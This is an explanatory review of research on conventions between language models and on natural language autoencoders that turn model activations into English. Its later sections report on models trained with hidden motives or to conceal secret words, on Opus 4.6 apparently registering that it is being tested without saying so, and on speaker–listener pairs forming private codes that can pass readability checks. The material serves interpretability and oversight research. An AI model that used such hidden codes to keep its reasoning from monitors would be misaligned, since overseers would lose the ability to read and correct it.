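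The original method found the target among 20 candidates 11.2% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. When Anand and colleagues gave the listener the speaker's rule, it was right 96.8% of the time, so the difficulty was in discovering the rule. They then penalised the speaker for reusing messages, kept the listener's successes in view for longer, and optimised the speaker first. With these changes, one of ten runs reached the full code and scored 87.8% on new objects, while the other nine averaged 14.1%. When GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than Opus, rewrote the listener's instructions, all four runs succeeded.

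The instructions also show what went wrong in a failed run, whereas a team score shows only that the pair was losing. In one failed run, the listener's instructions began "Split the 8-char message into three groups by POSITION", the rule that suits the easier game.

Some of this readability comes from the method. A model that writes English rewrote the instructions for both agents, so its tendency to choose obvious codes may have helped them agree. The objects were also strings of letters, and it is unclear whether instructions for a game about photographs would describe the code as fully.

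### Short names that people form and models often don't

People who talk repeatedly about something without a name soon settle on a short name for it. Psychologists call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two partners about how to see the thing. In Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, one human pair discussed a basket at length and ended up calling it the "scary rodent". This is also a private code, but its English words still fit the picture.

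In that experiment, partners matched 12 pictures of baskets by text chat, four times over. Accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% for pairs of people. For pairs of GPT-5.2 it fell from 92% to 77%, and they used about three times as many words as people did, with no decline over the rounds. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell steeply. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new wording to descriptions that had already worked.

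Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found something different with GPT-5. Their pairs described ten tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes, and swapped roles after every description. Each figure came up five times:

| Pair | Words per description, first to last block | Figure found, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 20 → 6 | 81% → 93% |
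| Two copies of GPT-5 | 58 → 56 | 56% → 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | about 30 at the end | 54% → about 70% |

The model pairs learned to understand each other and reused their wording more than people did, but they never shortened it. Analogies such as "the ice skater" made up 68% of the descriptions in human pairs but 5% in model pairs, which mostly listed shapes.

The two experiments differed in pictures, roles, models and prompts. To find out which difference mattered, some of the same researchers worked together on *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They used the baskets with pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of the newer GPT-5.5. One prompt asked for informative but concise messages, and the other explicitly told the speaker to shorten its descriptions from round to round.

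Under the first prompt, which made a general request to be concise, GPT-5.5 used 710 words per round and GPT-5.2 used 1,251, with little decline across rounds. Under the second, which told the models to shorten their descriptions, GPT-5.5 used 76% fewer words. By the fifth round it described all 12 baskets in about 33 words, with names such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and still placed 97.5% of them correctly. So the models can form short names, but they don't infer from a general request to be concise that their shared history lets them say less. The prompts also differed in format and other instructions, so the order to shorten may not explain the whole gap.

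Accuracy was high under both prompts this time. Unlike in the January experiment, the pairs could see the pictures from earlier rounds, so the earlier decline may have been partly due to memory.

### Whose short names?

A pair can reuse the same words without having agreed on them. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared real pairs with artificial ones, made by matching a round from one pair with a round from another about the same tangram. If wording depends on shared history, it should overlap more in real pairs, and among people it did by a wide margin. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs, so the overlap came from the model's usual way of describing shapes.

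GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, and almost any two long descriptions of the same figure share some phrase. With both scores near the maximum, the measure would not show a small effect of shared history. Message length is clearer evidence. Late in a session, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the models used about 90% as many.

If two copies of a model already describe things alike, a short name that works between them may fail with a person. Jones and colleagues tested this by prompting GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions over time. Pairs of GPT-5 and a person then sent messages as short as those between two people. They did somewhat better than before, but still clearly worse than two people. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt did very well. The researchers think partners need compatible ways of seeing a figure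 before they can settle on a name for it. That would also explain why GPT-4o benefited more from its own invented words than people did.

Training can produce short names that people understand. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a speaker and a listener, both based on the model Gemma 3, play simulated games in which each of four pictures came up five times. The speaker wrote four descriptions for every turn. They then trained the speaker, but not the listener, to prefer the shortest description that had led the listener to the target.

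People then took the listener's place. In a game about photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter while people's success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also answered faster than they did with a speaker trained only for success, whose messages about photographs grew 7% longer. A speaker trained only for brevity wrote shorter messages that communicated less well. Like the agents trained from scratch, the speaker trained for both needed a penalty on length, but its short messages were in English, and the listener that judged them in training couldn't drift.

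## Describing a model's internal activations in English

In most of the earlier games, a person could check a message by looking at the target. In 2026 researchers also trained language models to describe *activations*. An activation is a list of several thousand numbers that a language model computes for each token as it processes a text, so nobody can check a description of one just by looking at it.

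Activations can hold information that a model's written answer leaves out, which makes them interesting for safety testing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced a way to turn activations into text. An autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a restricted version of it, in this case a passage of English.

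### One round

The method is a reconstruction game, and both players start as copies of the model they describe:

1. The studied model, whose weights never change, reads ordinary text. The researchers take its activation for one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1.
2. The speaker gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation in the place of one token. It writes four or five short passages.
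3. The listener reads only this description. It is a copy of the studied model cut off after the chosen layer. A learned conversion turns its own activation at the end of the text into a guess at the original one.
4. The squared distance between the guess and the original is the error. The listener learns from it by ordinary supervised training, and the speaker learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

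The loss is therefore

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the activation and ĥ the listener's guess. The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. A score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the listener produced (0.8, 0.6). The squared error would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If that were the average error, and always predicting the average activation gave an error of 0.40, the variance explained would be 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.8.

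This loss doesn't require readable English. Because both players learn, they could develop private meanings, as the captioner and its listener seem to have done with "Mike has a hat".

### Summaries from another model

Plain copies of the studied model didn't work as players, because the speaker had never received an activation in place of a token and wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up, so the pair was developing an unreadable code.

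The researchers therefore gave both players a *warm start*. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one by listing the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage about arrests in Korea in 1519 that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", one item was that the name "Joseon Dynasty" had to be completed. The speaker then learned to write the summary from the activation, and the listener learned to produce the activation from the summary. This supervised stage brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

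Opus 4.5 wrote its summaries from the text alone, without seeing the activation, so they are guesses about what a model reading that text might represent. The speaker starts out by imitating these guesses.

Reinforcement learning then raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 processors.

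To keep the text readable during this stage, the researchers added a KL penalty with the warm-started speaker as the reference model. The text kept the format of Opus 4.5's summaries throughout training, but the writing got steadily worse.

### A fault traced to the training data

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, in one case Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the speaker on the tokens of that conversation. Its descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

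They found the same pattern in five conversations that each switched to a different language. The descriptions kept mentioning the language of the coming reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that the model had learned to look for a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which a foreign prompt had been translated into English but the response had not, and later found such examples in the training data.

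The check is convincing because the training data exist independently of the autoencoder, and the check would have found nothing if the lead were false. It confirms the theme that recurs across the descriptions, but not every sentence in them.

### How many of the claims are true

The same descriptions contain many made-up details. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text.

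Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. The text supported 64% of the claims about its theme, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about specific details. False claims were usually related to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the speaker named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

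Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

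Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the listener depends on specific details in the text. He took a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and reconstructed the activation from the edited text. An edit of this kind (the example is invented) would change "a review of a red bicycle" to "a review of a blue bicycle". The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Masking the content words ruined the reconstruction, while paraphrasing hardly affected it, so the listener was evidently relying on the gist of the text.

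### Starting from false descriptions

Since the speaker begins by imitating summaries, the quality of those summaries may determine how truthful it ends up. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, discusses an experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another on summaries that a Claude model had written to be false. They then had a language model judge how many of each speaker's claims were plausible, which here means true of the text or the world:

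| Warm-start summaries | Variance explained after reinforcement | Plausible claims before reinforcement | Plausible claims after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement made the false-start speaker slightly more truthful but the ordinary one much less truthful.

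The false summaries still carried usable information, since they tended to stay near the subject of the text and almost always quoted its last word correctly. A listener can also learn to interpret a wrong word, as Lee's translator did when "punk" came to mean "child". The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it keeps the speaker close to its starting point whether or not the speaker was truthful there.

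The experiment used one fairly small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own recipe for that model. Its percentages can't be compared directly with the 64%, 28% and 24% for Opus 4.6, because the judges and scoring differed, but its own two rows were judged and scored the same way.

### Why the reconstruction score cannot settle the matter

Denamganaï proved that a good reconstruction can never guarantee a description that people will read correctly. The proof takes a few lines. Let S be the speaker, L the listener, and σ any one-to-one rule that replaces each text with another text. Build a second autoencoder from the first. Its speaker writes σ(S(h)), and its listener applies the reverse rule σ<sup>−1</sup> before reading. Its guess is then

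L(σ<sup>−1</sup>(σ(S(h)))) = L(S(h))

The guess is the same for every activation, so any score that depends only on the guesses is also the same. This is the counting argument from the three-object game, applied to whole passages of text.

People reading the relabelled text have no rule for reversing the relabelling. A second proposition is that a reader M who takes the relabelled text at face value does exactly as well as a reader of the original text who first applies the relabelling σ to it. If a reader's success depends on what the words mean, some relabelling will change it.

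An example can start from one of Denamganaï's test conversations, in which a user was creating a "reality-shifting" adventure. Suppose another user was writing about time travel, and the rule σ swaps the two terms wherever they occur. The errors are invented:

| Conversation about | Original description | Relabelled description | Reconstruction error of both autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality shifting | "a reality-shifting story" | "a time-travelling story" | 0.08 |
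| Time travel | "a time-travelling story" | "a reality-shifting story" | 0.12 |

A reader of the relabelled text will be wrong about both conversations, and the errors will give no warning.

Tests for hidden codes might not catch such a swap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their speakers' descriptions, shuffled the passages and translated them into French, and the variance explained fell only slightly each time. This is good evidence that the descriptions didn't carry hidden information in odd wording or punctuation. But if the swap extended to synonyms, "a tale of journeys through time" would still lead the listener to reality shifting, and the autoencoder would pass these tests.

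The propositions concern what is possible, not what training produces. An autoencoder that began with ordinary English would incur a large KL penalty if it swapped its words, so the KL penalty differs between relabellings even though the reconstruction score doesn't. Denamganaï also notes that reconstruction and readability may still be correlated among the autoencoders that people train. The evidence is mixed. Within each of Anthropic's three training runs, the descriptions became more informative as the variance explained rose. Across the runs, Opus 4.6 had the lowest variance explained but the best results on four of five tests of informativeness, though the researchers caution that the models differ in other ways.

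### Recognising the conversation but missing the false account

Denamganaï then measured what readers can get from real descriptions. He used the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with 96 and 93 real conversations between users and chatbots. The test is a referential game whose candidates are short written accounts:

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes a true account of one aspect of it, such as the topic or what the user asked for.
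2. The same model edits this account into up to eight false ones, each with one or two claims changed. In one of them, the reality-shifting adventure became a time-travelling one.
3. Filters remove false accounts that are clumsy or that might be true of the conversation.
4. A reader sees the accounts together with a description of one activation, taken near the end of the conversation, and picks the account that the description supports.

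The main reader was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another language model, standing in for a person. Its score is the share of false accounts that the true account beats, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

An edited account can look edited, which lets a reader do better than guessing without any evidence. Denamganaï measured this by giving the reader a description from the wrong conversation. He called the result the floor and reported how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the right description covers:

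gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With Qwen's descriptions, the reader scored 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, so the gain was 0.052/0.437, or 12%.

For comparison, he ran an easier version in which the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations. He also gave the reader the conversation itself in place of the description:

| What the reader saw | Gain, accounts of other conversations | Gain, close false accounts | Gain, close false accounts with the true one reworded |
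|---|---|---|---|
| Description of Qwen's activation | 73% | 12% | 13% |
| Description of Gemma's activation | 77% | 26% | 25% |
| The conversation (Qwen's set) | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |

The descriptions usually made clear which conversation they belonged to, but they gave little help in rejecting an account that matched the conversation except for one wrong detail. This fits the training, in which the speaker never has to rule out a close alternative. Agents in the earlier games also tended to leave out distinctions they didn't need to tell the target from the distractors.

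The score for the conversation is near-perfect partly because of how Denamganaï built the test. One filter kept only false accounts that a model reading the conversation had already rejected. Still, a much smaller program that only checks whether one text implies another gained 63% from the conversation and didn't gain significantly from the descriptions of either model.

Some of the speaker's errors may occur because the activation lacks the details. Denamganaï trained a linear model to predict the content of a conversation directly from Qwen's activation. It recognised the conversation about as well as the reader of the descriptions did, but its gain against close false accounts was 17%, and only 5% when he reworded the true account. Dingeto likewise found that specific facts were about three times harder to recover from the activation than the gist, and concluded that most of the missing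 details were absent from it. The speakers fill in missing details instead of leaving them out.

### Private conventions between the two players

Another possible explanation is that the descriptions contain the details in a form only the trained listener can decode. To test this, Denamganaï used the listeners, which convert any text into a vector, to measure how closely a description's vector matched that of a candidate account. He compared each autoencoder's own listener with the other autoencoder's listener, which had never trained with that speaker.

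For Qwen's descriptions, the outside listener did about as well as the speaker's own partner, with gains that differed by 0.3 percentage points. For Gemma's, the partner gained 12 points more than the outsider, which is evidence of a private convention. However, when Denamganaï reworded the true account, the outsider did better than the partner by 18 points, a reversal he couldn't explain.

Readers of either autoencoder's descriptions could not reliably reject false accounts that were close to the true one, even when the autoencoder had no detectable private convention. Gemma's own listener gained only about 22% from Gemma's descriptions, so whatever the pair shared in private did not fully describe the conversation.

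He also had an outside model reword Qwen's descriptions and measured how far the reconstruction moved, on a scale where 1 is the distance to another conversation's description. Rewording moved it by a median of only 0.02, but shuffling the words moved it by 0.15, and about 5% of the rewordings moved it by more than 0.25 even though they seemed to mean the same thing. A person couldn't tell from the text which descriptions were sensitive to rewording.

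Private codes can still form in this kind of training. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial texts, made by filling slots in a template, so that he knew every fact an activation could reflect. In all five runs with standard training, the listener came to depend on false statements. When he replaced it with a separately trained listener, this dependence fell from 53–89% of the statements in the affected slots to 8–23%. In one code, the speaker passed information through statements about a slot that the studied model hadn't read yet, so those statements described nothing in the activation.

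### Small models, and facts anyone can look up

Denamganaï tested models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, using one autoencoder for each. Anthropic's speakers for much larger models may describe activations more accurately. Denamganaï's reader also saw only one description of one token, whereas Anthropic's researchers read descriptions of many neighbouring tokens and trust the claims that recur. Either difference could raise the gains, but nobody has run the test with close false accounts on a model of Opus 4.6's size.

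The other reply is that the test measures the wrong thing. People can read a conversation to find out what it was about, and Denamganaï himself proved that a description can't contain more information than the conversation does about facts the conversation settles. Descriptions are useful if they reveal something that isn't in the text, such as an intention. He answers that checkable facts are the easy case, and that an autoencoder that fails on them gives us no reason to trust it on the rest. That seems a good reason for caution, though a speaker could be poor at describing the details of a text and still good at describing a plan.

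He tested one fact of this other kind, whether a hint changed a model's answer. Both models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint pointing to one option, such as a professor's opinion. Separate runs without the hint showed that it sometimes changed the answer and sometimes pointed to the answer the model gave anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike, so a reader can't tell from the text which hints mattered.

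A simple linear test on the activation just before the answer, given one case of each kind, ranked them correctly 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. The descriptions of the same activations never mentioned the hint, and no reader of them gained more than 8%. The activation therefore contained information that the speaker left out. Denamganaï read only this position in full. In a smaller check at the end of the hint, the descriptions did echo its content, whether or not the hint changed the answer.

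Other results are more encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to follow a hidden motive, and asked it to identify the motive. According to Anthropic, the agent, which could not search the training data, succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in under 3% without one. The speaker in this test began as a copy of the manipulated model, so its own weights also held traces of the motive. The success may therefore not have come from reading activations, though that doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants the answer.

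*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests models trained to conceal a secret word. The researchers described the difference between each altered model's activations and those of its original, and recovered the word for most of the models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that such models hint at the word without saying it. It also gives the usual objection to such methods, that the speaker writing the descriptions may just be rewriting the text the model is processing. A fair test would therefore compare the method with somebody who reads the hints and guesses the word.

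Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations indicated 16% of the time that the model was aware of being tested, although it never wrote this. The figure was below 1% in real use by people who had agreed to share their data. The test figure also fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argues that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would do the same, so the experiments don't show that the state is a belief.

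### Training for more than reconstruction

Denamganaï proposes adding false accounts that are close to the true ones to training, so that the speaker would also have to help a reader reject them. This would turn the reconstruction game into a referential game with difficult distractors. He has not tried it. It would require accounts known to be true or false, which are easy to produce for the content of a conversation but very hard to produce for a model's intentions.

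Dingeto changed the studied model instead. During its training, he added small extra outputs that had to predict chosen facts from its activations, which kept those facts easy to extract. New speakers were then trained on such models. On his artificial texts, their descriptions gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the descriptions were correct only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never without the change. A separate program could check the chosen facts against the activation, so people didn't have to rely on the speaker's English alone.
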